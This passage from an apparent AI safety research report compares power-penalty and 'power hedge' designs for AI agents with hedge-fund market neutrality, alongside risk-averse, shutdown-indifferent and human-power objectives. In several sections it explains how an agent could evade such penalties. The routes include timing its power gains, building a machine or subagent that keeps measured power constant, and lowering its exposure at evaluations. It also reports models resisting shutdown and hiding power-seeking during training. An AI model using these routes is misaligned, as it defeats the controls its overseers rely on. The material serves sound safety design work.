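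Limits complement re-estimation because they can stop the agent after a sudden change, while the estimates are still out of date. A worst-case ratio seems most useful when the possible exposures lie in a narrow range. If the exposures could run from 0.5 to 3, that ratio would probably prevent most useful work.

### When the agent moves its own exposure

Hedge funds cause most of the changes in their own betas. Patton and Ramadorai matched some of the funds that bet both for and against shares with their managers' reported holdings. On average, changes in how much of each share the managers held accounted for 73% of the variation in beta, while changes in the shares' own betas accounted for 17%. An AI agent could similarly change its exposure by learning a skill, requesting a tool or moving to a different part of a project.

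The funds' exposures also tended to fall during the month and were lowest just before the funds reported their returns, which makes them harder to monitor. Patton and Ramadorai suggest that short-lived contracts may simply have been expiring, or that managers may have been making their funds look safer. An agent's exposure might likewise be lowest at scheduled evaluations, whether or not the agent intended it, and a developer who measured it only then would underestimate it.

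An agent that can choose when to gain power also undermines the reassurance in Lewellen and Nagel's argument. Take an original example in which a goal's exposure alternates between 1.5 in busy weeks and 0.5 in quiet ones. The designer sets the hedge ratio at the average, 1. If the agent's hedged reward is

(exposure − hedge ratio) × change in POWER

then it earns 0.05 by gaining 0.1 of POWER in a busy week. By giving up the same 0.1 in a quiet week, it earns another 0.05, because the refund is larger than the loss to its goal. It can repeat this indefinitely and make 0.1 per cycle, although its exposure is correctly hedged on average.

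An investor with the same changing beta can't make the market rise in the busy weeks. To remove the agent's profit, the designer would have to switch the hedge ratio between 1.5 and 0.5 at the right times, which requires knowing about each change in exposure at least as soon as the agent does.

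## Exposure that remains after hedging

An agent that gains power in busy weeks and gives it up in quiet ones can have an average exposure of zero and still benefit from every cycle. Whether its objective counts as neutral to power depends on what "neutral" means. In a similar dispute over the word in the early 1990s, the timber company Weyerhaeuser sued its investment manager, Geewax Terker, over whether it had followed a market-neutral strategy. Patton reports that Geewax Terker settled for $8 million, almost as much as Weyerhaeuser had originally given it to manage.

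### Five kinds of neutrality

Patton defines five kinds of neutrality between a fund's return and the market's. The last column below is this report's own restatement for AI objectives. It replaces the fund's return with a state's *hedged value*, V_R(s) − h × POWER(s), where h is the hedge ratio.

| Kind | For a neutral fund, the market's return does not affect | For a neutral objective, POWER does not affect |
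|---|---|---|
| Mean | the fund's expected return | the average hedged value |
| Variance | how widely the fund's return varies | how widely hedged values vary |
| Value-at-risk | the cut-off for the fund's worst 10% of returns | the cut-off for the best 10% of hedged values |
| Tail | the chance of an extreme loss, even in a market crash | the chance of an extremely high hedged value, even at extreme POWER |
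| Complete | anything about the distribution of the fund's return | anything about the distribution of hedged values |

The restatement concerns the best outcomes instead of the worst because an agent heads for the states with the highest hedged values.

A beta of zero doesn't guarantee any of these. In the three-wing building, for example, goal A's hedged value was still highest in the most powerful wing.

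Even with mean neutrality, an agent may still favor high-POWER states. Suppose it can choose among ten low-POWER and ten high-POWER states. Hedged values average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.1 in the low-POWER group and 0.3 in the high-POWER group. If the values are normally distributed, the best of the twenty states is in the high-POWER group about 96% of the time. An investor would see the wider spread as extra risk, but it helps the agent, which can pick the best state.

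Patton tested 1,423 hedge funds in five styles, using monthly returns from 1993 to 2003. The earlier figure of about a quarter applies only to the market-neutral style. Of the 171 funds in that style, 29% failed a joint test of neutrality, and 21% failed in ways that a risk-averse investor would dislike, such as falling when the market falls. Failure rates in the other styles ranged from 50% to 86%, so the market-neutral funds were more neutral than the rest.

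Nearly all the evidence that the market-neutral funds weren't neutral concerned their average returns. About 28% failed the mean neutrality test, but only 4% failed the variance neutrality test, which is about what chance would produce. None of the 59 funds with enough data failed the value-at-risk test. The low failure rates on these last two tests are weak evidence of neutrality, because the typical fund had only 42 months of data, and funds that last long enough for the more demanding tests may be more neutral than the rest.

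The funds that failed to be market neutral in ways investors dislike earned 1.19% a month, against 0.79% for the others, during a decade when the market rose. Similarly, a developer who kept the best-performing "power-neutral" agents might be selecting those with the most remaining exposure to power.

Patton found that an index of market-neutral funds passed every test, probably because the funds' exposures offset one another. Offsetting would help a developer much less. If one agent has an exposure of 0.3 and another has −0.3, their average is zero, but the first agent still has a reason to gain power.

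### Rare, large gains in power

Tail neutrality matters most to a designer whose main fear is a takeover. Adapted to power, Patton's measure of tail dependence is the limit, as q approaches 0, of

Pr[hedged value is in its top q | POWER is in its top q]

If the limit is above zero, extremely high hedged values have a real chance of occurring even at the most extreme levels of POWER.

An ordinary estimate of exposure can miss this. Suppose a designer has data on 1,000 states. POWER and hedged value each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated, except in one state that offers near-total control, where POWER is 0.45 above average and hedged value is 0.5 above average. This state adds only about 0.02 to the measured exposure, less than the standard error of 0.03. Raising the hedge ratio by 0.02 would lower the state's hedged value by only about 0.01, so the agent would still go there.

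Tail neutrality is also the hardest kind to test. Only 15 of the market-neutral funds had enough data for Patton's test, and one failed. Brown and Spitzer (2006), in *Caught by the tail*, got around the shortage by pooling 1,162 funds of many styles and treating the worst tenth of months as crashes. They counted how often funds and the market had bad months together, and combined the counts into an odds ratio:

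(both bad × neither bad) ÷ (only the fund bad × only the market bad)

If funds and the market were unrelated, both would be in their worst tenth in 1% of months, and the ratio would be 1. If this happened in 3% of months, the ratio would be about 5. A ratio above 1 is normal for funds that are positively correlated with the market, so Brown and Spitzer also compare the result with what ordinary correlation would produce.

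They conclude that hedge funds are not tail neutral, because the funds become more sensitive to the market when it falls sharply. Spreading money over many funds doesn't remove this risk, since they tend to do badly in the same months. Patton suggests that the two studies differ partly because the worst tenth of months provides more data than true extremes do. A developer could pool tests of many agents in the same way, although a test of the top tenth of situations may not show what an agent would do with a chance of near-total control.

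### A shared exposure nobody measured

Each of the five kinds of neutrality refers to a factor that someone has chosen to measure. In August 2007, many funds with little exposure to the stock market lost money at the same time because they shared another exposure.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied funds that use computer models to buy some shares and bet against others. Many of these funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, although the market moved relatively little. Most kept losing on 9 August, when the S&P 500 fell nearly 3%, and prices partly recovered the next day. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds.

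Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds used similar models and held many of the same positions. The forced sales lowered the prices of shares these funds owned, and purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money, $400 million of shares it expects to rise and $400 million of bets against other shares. If forced trading moves both sides 3% the wrong way, the fund loses $24 million, even with a beta of zero and no change in the index. Many funds then cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same direction and left those funds with less to gain from Friday's recovery.

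The evidence is indirect because hedge funds keep their holdings secret. Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. It suffered similar losses in August 2007 but showed no sign of stress during the turmoil of August 1998. Their 2011 study of the same events used data on individual trades and found that investors had been closing positions in similar portfolios since July. It also suggests that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew their capital, starting on 8 August.

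The funds' residuals therefore had a common factor, which was holding the same positions as other quantitative funds. The effect of even a weak common factor can be large. If each of n residuals has variance σ², and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of 100 uncorrelated residuals has a standard deviation 10% as large as a single residual's, but a correlation of 0.1 between each pair raises that to 33%.

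A power hedge could also create this kind of common factor. Suppose a company hedges 100 agents against the same POWER index, and the index leaves out influence over the employees who approve the agents' requests. All 100 objectives would still reward that influence. The funds in 2007 generally didn't know how crowded their strategy had become, but a developer could look for crowding by checking whether the residuals of different goals are correlated.

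### How optimisation finds the gaps

The hedge funds were exposed to forced selling without seeking it. But an agent that maximises a hedged objective benefits from any power that the measure misses, and it is more likely to find some as it compares more plans.

An original calculation shows how this can happen even when the errors are random. Suppose the true power that plans provide has a standard deviation of 0.1, each unit of it is worth 1 to the agent's goal, and the noise in measured power has a quarter of the variance of true power. As explained earlier, noise of this size lowers the estimated hedge ratio to 0.8. The part of each plan's value that has nothing to do with power also has a standard deviation of 0.1. If all these quantities are independent and follow bell curves, the agent's best plan has the following power on average, compared with a typical plan:

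| Plans compared | Measured power | True power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0 | +0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | +0.09 |

The regression makes the hedged objective uncorrelated with measured power, but it is still correlated with true power. A developer who watched only measured power would see no change as the agent searched more widely, even though the agent's true power rose by almost one standard deviation.

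Random errors are a fairly mild problem, since true power rises slowly even with a huge increase in search. A capable agent might instead find a plan that exploits how the designers defined the measure of power.

### Keeping measured power constant

Turner described such a plan when explaining why an agent's own goal should replace AUP's auxiliary goals. Suppose a penalty measures power by how well the agent could achieve a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. The agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent acts as though its aim were to stay switched on, the machine holds the agent's chances of staying on at their original level.

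The penalty depends on how well the agent could do if it pursued the auxiliary goal, and the machine keeps that constant. But the agent is pursuing a different goal, so the machine never intervenes. For example, a takeover might raise the agent's attainable utility from 50 to 95 for the auxiliary goal of staying on, and from 20 to 90 for its own goal. The machine reduces the measured change from 45 to 0, but the agent can still attain 90 for its own goal.

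A similar trick could work against POWER, even though it averages over many goals. If the index contains 1,000 equally weighted goals and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's own goal contributes at most 0.001 to POWER. A machine that restricted the agent whenever it pursued any of the other goals would leave POWER almost unchanged.

Turner's own-goal penalty closes this loophole, but at the cost of penalising ordinary progress on the task.

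### Moving power to another system

An agent may also be able to leave its own abilities unchanged and give power to another system. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this the subagent problem. Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes a robot whose goal is to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and entering one lets the robot teleport anywhere from then on. To discourage the robot from entering them, the designers penalise changes in its ability to reach a red button, which it can reach only by teleporting.

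The penalty works at first. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, and if the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one.

But suppose the robot can build a second robot from parts lying nearby. The original robot stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its measured ability doesn't change. The second robot then enters a teleporter and goes straight to the blue button. The original robot does nothing from then on, and under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing never brings a penalty.

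The second robot might still affect the penalty by making it easier or harder for the original to reach the red button. The original can prevent this by how it programs the second robot. If the original ever heads for the button, the second robot must help or hinder it just enough to keep its chances of getting there the same. Otherwise, the second robot can do as it likes. The original never heads for the button, so this rule never restricts the second robot in practice.

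*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that the problem arises because these penalties depend on what the agent could do in future. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by restricting its own future actions, even without building anything. In one example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past a forbidden button without ever becoming more able to reach it.

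Subagents can defeat any of these penalties under the stepwise inaction baseline. Under the original inaction baseline, a penalty on lost ability still works. For example, if the robot has to give up its own legs to build a second robot, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. A penalty on gained ability, which is the kind needed to hedge power, mostly fails.

A hedge that also rewards losses of power would make the problem worse. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent transfers its access to a copy of itself, so that its own POWER falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The agent receives a bonus of 0.5, while the copy keeps the access.

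One solution might be to count the subagent's power as the agent's own, but designers would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot whose program keeps it away from the red button with a boulder whose momentum carries it past the button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and it is hard to say why the robot is different. On their own systems, developers could at least record which copies a software agent starts and which accounts it shares. They would be less likely to notice power that the agent gives to a person or an outside program.

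In a comment on the teleporter example, Turner called the gap between measured and actual power the main open challenge in impact measurement, but thought it should be possible to define an agent's own power robustly. Turner also doubted that an agent with a penalty on its own goal would gain from building a subagent, because a subagent that kept the agent's measured ability low would also keep the agent from achieving its goal.

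Armstrong replied that the agent could get around this with careful timing. Suppose the subagent takes ten turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the subagent spends one turn restraining the agent before it starts on the goal. If the agent pauses for a turn and finishes late, the subagent starts on the goal immediately. The subagent starts at the same time in both cases, so continuing to build never looks better than pausing, and the agent incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent can stay idle forever.

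Turner largely agreed that agents can undermine the penalty by restricting their own future actions. Better designs had solved earlier problems with AUP, so Turner expected that another might solve this one too, but acknowledged that none of the improvements so far had done so.

### How fund managers game their measures

Fund managers have similar opportunities when investors judge them by a formula, such as the popular Sharpe ratio, which divides a fund's average return above the safe interest rate by the standard deviation of its returns. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) shows how a manager with no skill can maximise this ratio. The manager sells options, which bring in regular payments in exchange for giving up the highest returns and covering other investors' losses in a crash. The fund makes steady, modest profits until a crash comes.

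Integral Investment Management, a fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998, apparently relied in part on this strategy. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

Hedging away beta doesn't prevent this. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, consider a manager whom investors judge by the average return left after a beta hedge (alpha) divided by the variability of that hedged return. When the benchmark is a single index, a manager with no skill maximizes this ratio by holding the index and selling options on it.

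In a simplified example made up for this report, the market falls 10%, stays level or rises 10% in an ordinary month, with equal probability. A fund holds the index and each month sells the right to all the index's gains for 4% of the fund's value, slightly more than the 3.33% those gains are worth on average. The fund's beta over the ordinary months is 0.5.

| Market return | Fund return | Return after hedging |
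|---|---|---|
| −10% | −6% | −1% |
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 4% | −1% |
| −30% (crash) | −26% | −11% |

The hedged return averages 0.67% in ordinary months, which an investor might mistake for skill. The investor would find no sign of the 11% loss in the fund's record until a crash happened.

Guasoni and colleagues also find that this strategy brings only a small improvement if options sell at the price a standard theory predicts, and detecting that improvement would take thousands of months of data. The strategy works much better when buyers overpay for options. Similarly, leakage from a power hedge depends both on how much the measure undervalues some kinds of power and on how hard the agent searches for them.

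Some measures are harder to game. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007) identifies conditions under which a manipulation-proof measure exists. Such a measure resembles the average of a utility function over the fund's history, where the function counts large losses more than proportionally. With one standard function of this type, −1/(2 × (1 + return)²), a month that loses half the fund's value cancels about 150 months of 1% gains, compared with 50 in a simple average of returns.

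A designer could similarly make the penalty for gaining power rise more steeply as gains get larger, so that one large gain incurs a bigger penalty than many small gains with the same total. This would discourage the agent from a takeover that the measure detects, but not from one that it misses, because the penalty on zero measured power would still be zero.

Foster and Young are more pessimistic about paying managers than about measuring their performance. In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, they prove that managers with no skill can collect a sizeable share of the fees meant for skilled ones, even under contracts that delay bonuses and penalize poor results. The published version concludes that investors can't tell the two groups apart from their returns alone, and would also need to see managers' positions and strategies. For an AI agent, this would mean inspecting the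 accounts, permissions and running programs it controls, instead of relying on a single power score.

### The objective the system actually learns

The discussion so far assumes that the agent pursues the objective its designers gave it. A trained system might pursue something else, which is why Hubinger doubted that adding an impact penalty to the training objective would help. Hubinger acknowledged that the penalty could make it easier for training to find a well-behaved system, but thought it would be hard to know whether this had worked.

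Suppose developers train an office agent with a perfect penalty for power, but the only way to gain power during training is to obtain administrator passwords. The agent could learn to avoid passwords rather than power and still earn exactly the same rewards in training. If it later gets a budget and permission to hire contractors, it may be as exposed to those kinds of power as an agent trained without a hedge.

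Hubinger would prefer to check how the trained system works internally. But as a commenter pointed out, a deceptive system might produce whatever result would pass the check and behave differently at other times.

Turner now holds a related view and warns, in a note added to the 2020 own-goal proposal, that the proposal wrongly treats reward functions as specifying goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce such an agent, because rewards mainly determine which of the system's tendencies training strengthens or weakens. A 2023 note limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms that adjust the agent's behaviour directly without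 learning a model of its environment.

If Turner is right, λ affects how strongly training discourages whatever the agent was doing when its POWER rose. The trained agent doesn't treat λ as a penalty to weigh against its goal. It might end up with a general aversion to power or only a few narrow habits, and setting λ equal to the goal's exposure wouldn't guarantee either outcome.

If Turner is right, some kinds of leakage are also less likely, because an agent that doesn't care about reward has no reason to look for gaps in the power measure. But training could still reinforce a loophole that the agent found by accident, and some systems might learn to predict what earns reward and plan for it.

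Some recent models reason about what their evaluators want. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and observed elaborate examples of it by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at improving a model's capabilities. Models can guess wrong. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly recognises an alignment test but concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, when it should refuse the dangerous ones. A model could misjudge a power charge in the same way and gather power because it thinks the test rewards initiative.

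*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from taking them into account when acting. It finds some evidence in recent incidents that models can know the consequences without taking them into account, so an agent might correctly explain that a step would give it too much power and then take the step anyway. It also describes evidence that models sometimes base their behaviour on how that behaviour will affect later versions of themselves. Such a model might avoid power during training to keep training from changing its goals, and developers who measured its exposure at that stage would underestimate it.

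## Other ways to reduce the payoff from power

Hedging requires an estimate of how much power helps an agent achieve its goal, and the agent can exploit errors in that estimate. Four other designs don't require the estimate. One gives the agent diminishing returns to resources, another makes it indifferent to when it shuts down, a third prioritizes low impact over the agent's task, and the fourth rewards the agent for the power of the people around it.

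### Diminishing returns to resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar or hour of computing matters less to them than the one before. Such a system would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The recommended utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. An agent with α = 0.01 and no other wealth ranks four options very differently from an agent whose utility is linear in dollars:

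| Option | Linear utility | Utility with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for sure | 100 | 0.63 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 50% chance of $1 trillion | 500 billion | 0.50 |
| 60% chance of $1 trillion | 600 billion | 0.60 |

The risk-averse agent's utility can't exceed 1, so the agent gains almost nothing when the prize grows from $1,000 to $1 trillion. In hedging terms, the design makes the goal itself less exposed to power.

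This would let people pay a misaligned agent not to rebel. Suppose the agent gives a takeover a 50% chance of success, expects nothing if it fails, and sees only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. It prefers the promise if

0.51 × u(payment) > 0.5

which requires a payment of about $394. An agent with linear utility would want 98% of everything it could win by taking over.

The design also tolerates large errors in α. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the agent would be almost indifferent to risk for sums of around $1,000, and the payment needed would rise to about $3.94 million. Forethought converts this to roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be much less than the agent's work is worth. But if α were above about 0.07, the agent would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept the 51% chance of $394.

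Diminishing returns are not enough if utility has no upper limit. Suppose an agent has logarithmic utility, and would have $1,000 after a failed takeover and $1 trillion after a successful one. It would need a guaranteed $32 million or so to give up a 50% chance of success, and that sum would grow without limit as the prize grew.

The main objection is that a risk-averse agent still benefits from power that makes success more certain. In the table, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% is worth 0.1, however large the prize. An agent that was 99% sure a takeover would succeed would attempt it unless it was even surer of being paid under a deal. Forethought accepts this, and expects deals to work mainly with less powerful systems that have more reason to doubt a takeover would succeed.

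Caution learned on small gambles might also not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world, which developers can't offer in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested them on astronomically large ones. After training, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose the safe option about 70% of the time, up from about 2%, but it still chose to "rebel" in almost a third of cases. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also produced risk aversion in unfamiliar situations, in models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, but leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

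Frontier models already show some risk aversion, though much less than the proposal requires. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and 15% at $10 million. Even with the smaller α, Forethought's agent would give up 86% of the expected value of a 50% chance of $10 million.

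A risk-averse agent can still take risks at work. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's. Forethought suggests paying AI systems in a similar way.

### Indifference to the time of shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley focuses on a single form of power, the ability to keep running. A *trajectory* is everything that happens until an agent shuts down. Thornley's agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). They prefer good work to bad if both trajectories end at the same time, but have no preference between trajectories that end at different times. In practice, they choose between those at random.

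Together with some other conditions, POST implies that an agent will never give something up just to make an earlier or later shutdown more likely. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*. In one test, an agent is writing a legal brief. There is a 65% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, in which case it would score 9. The expected score is 5.1. The agent could spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but the brief would then score 2 points less at either time. The expected score would rise to 5.5, so an agent that maximises it writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because the brief would be worse whenever shutdown came.

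Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function, DReST, to train such agents. The agent faces the same situation many times, and on attempt i it receives

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × score ÷ best possible score for that length

Here n is the number of times the agent has already chosen that trajectory length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the shorter of two lengths on its first two attempts. On the third, its best short trajectory would get a reward of 0.9 and its best long one would get 1.11, so it has a reason to switch. Dividing by the best possible score removes the usual advantage of running for longer, which a hedge would have to estimate and subtract.

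*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents in gridworlds and to language models. In the gridworlds, conventionally trained agents always chose the same length in a given level, while the DReST agents varied their choices. The DReST agents also did 11% to 17% better on new levels, measured against the best possible score for the length they chose, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting.

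After finding that the order of the options had affected some early results, the researchers repeated the language-model experiments in October 2026. The updated *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives the share of answers in which models paid to influence their shutdown time. In the last two columns, doing so raised the expected score only slightly:

| Model | Conventional reward | DReST | Conventional reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
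|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST did more than make the models' answers random. The models still influenced shutdown in about 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both times without making it worse at either. But on the main test, every model still gave something up to influence shutdown most of the time. The models were also making choices in written scenarios, not acting as working agents.

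POST also excludes only one kind of exposure. A neutral agent could still want money or passwords that would improve its work no matter when it is shut down. POST alone doesn't solve the subagent problem either, although exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. One of the DReST training prompts shows how this could happen. An analysis scores up to 5 if the agent shuts down early and up to 9 if it shuts down late. A POST agent chooses each half the time and averages 7, while an ordinary agent gets 9. The experiments still count the POST agent as fully useful, because they compare its work only with the best possible work in a run of the same length. The loss would disappear where the agent can't choose when to shut down. The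 experiments haven't yet measured how useful neutral agents are in the ordinary sense, which would count this loss.

Thorstad also questions whether the tax is justified. In one study of thirteen models, the three most capable resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. But in a follow-up, telling three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down eliminated the resistance. Clearer instructions take much less work than a new training method, though they may not help with an agent that understands a shutdown request and has its own reasons to refuse.

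### Ranking low impact above the task

In Nayebi's ranking of five objectives, low impact comes fourth and the task last. To keep them in that order, the objectives' weights must satisfy

α₄ > (2B/c) × α₅

where α₄ is the weight on low impact and α₅ is the weight on the task. Task reward lies between −B and B, so 2B is the most that one choice can gain over another. The smallest impact penalty that the ranking must enforce is c. If B is 1 and c is 0.01, low impact needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. If c is 0.001, it needs more than 2,000 times the weight.

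The designer therefore needs to know only the largest possible task reward, not how much of it depends on power. In hedging terms, this is a cap, since the agent can accept impacts smaller than c to do better at its task, but no task reward can make up for a larger impact.

Most useful actions have some impact under AUP, the basis of Nayebi's measure. In the robot's first building, climbing the stairs changes how well the robot could achieve each of the four goals, so a robot that ranked AUP above its task would never reach the library. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that ordinary work doesn't affect, such as keeping the power supply running. But they would then have to foresee which changes matter, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

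Nayebi's agent must also propose each action and wait for a person to approve it. This gives people a chance to stop a harmful plan that the impact measure misses, but it slows the work. Any subagents it creates must inherit the same five objectives, which deals with one form of the subagent problem.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the chance of breaking a safety objective is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive than it looks. It requires the safety margin for each objective to exceed

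2M × γ/(1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. The margin for low impact is less than α₄. But M is more than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1/8, which means a discount rate below 1/9.

This calculation is original, and it implies that the guarantee doesn't apply to agents that plan far ahead. The design might still work for them, since its safety objectives cover only one step ahead. However, a one-step measure can miss effects that build up slowly, and AUP's did.

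### Rewarding human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent with no task of its own. Its objective is the power of the people around it. The agent doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. Instead, it estimates how many different things each person could bring about. Person h's power in state s is

W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ

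where the sum covers all of the person's possible goals g. V(s, g) is the probability that the person would achieve g, given what they know, how well they plan and how others behave. Someone who can choose any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

A value of ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable options. When ζ is 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can give any one result a probability of 1/2. Squaring that probability gives 1/4, and the sum over the four results is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so this person has 0 bits.

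To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

U(s) = −[Σ 2^(−W_h(s))]^η

where the sum is now over people and η is greater than 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the agent takes away one person's only choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the total exceeds 1 however much power the other person gains. A simple total of bits would allow the trade, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 1. Setting η above 1 also discourages large swings in people's power over time.

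The agent adds up U over time, discounting later values. It favours actions with higher totals but doesn't always take the one with the highest, which should reduce the harm from errors in the measure. It also assumes that people plan for the worst action it hasn't publicly ruled out. This gives it a reason to make binding commitments, such as labelling its buttons correctly, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do.

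In hedging terms, the objective rewards the agent for other people's exposure to power but doesn't remove the agent's own. Suppose η is 2 and a larger computing budget would let the agent give both people a second bit of power. U would rise from −1 to −0.25, so the agent would have a reason to seek the budget. Heitzig and Potham also want the agent to have an incentive to protect itself from disempowerment.

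A reward for human power would discourage an agent from gaining power at people's expense, such as by trapping the person in Harris and Suo's maze. But the same reward would encourage the agent to gain power when that would make it a better helper.

The measure also depends on which goals the designers include. If the goals cover 1,000 colours of wallpaper and little else, a person who can choose any colour has about 10 bits of power, even with no say over anything important. An agent could then score well by offering people trivial choices.

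### Comparison with the hedge

The designs differ in what they require designers to measure, what happens if the measure is wrong, and how much performance they give up:

| Design | What designers must measure | If the measure or training is wrong | Task performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power hedge | POWER and the goal's exposure to it | The agent seeks power that the measure misses | Most for goals that depend on power |
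| Diminishing returns | Choices between gambles over resources | The agent takes a large gamble, or steals small sums | Probably little, apart from the payments |
| Indifference to shutdown | The time of shutdown and the best score for each time | The agent pays to delay shutdown | Large if the agent chooses when to shut down |
| Low impact ranked first | Changes in auxiliary goals and the largest task reward | Missed impacts go unpunished, or harmless ones block the task | Possibly all of it |
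| Human power | What each person could achieve | The agent gives people the wrong options | Depends on whether people's requests serve the measure |

Risk aversion and indifference to shutdown are clearly easier to measure than POWER. Developers can see which gamble an agent chose or when it shut down, but they would have to estimate POWER across many goals and situations. Both designs still depend on training that carries over to situations the developers can't test. A hedge has the same problem, because a trained system may not learn the hedged objective, and it also requires developers to measure power.

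The human-power objective requires the most measurement, because it needs a model of what every affected person could do. Ranked objectives require less, but could reduce performance the most if the impact measure counts ordinary work as impact.

A designer could also combine a hedge with either of the first two designs. With α at 0.01 and a guaranteed payment of $1,000, a risk-averse agent would gain only about 0.00005 in utility from a takeover that was certain to succeed. Even a very small penalty on power would outweigh that gain, so the hedge could work even if its ratio were far too low, provided the measure of power registered the takeover at all.

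Making an AI indifferent to shutdown could reduce how much reward it loses to a hedge. In the building with three wings, the off-switch roughly doubled goal B's exposure, and hedging at the higher ratio made the robot lose some of its reward. If training had already made the robot neutral about shutdown, the designer could leave the off-switch out of the estimate and keep the lower ratio.
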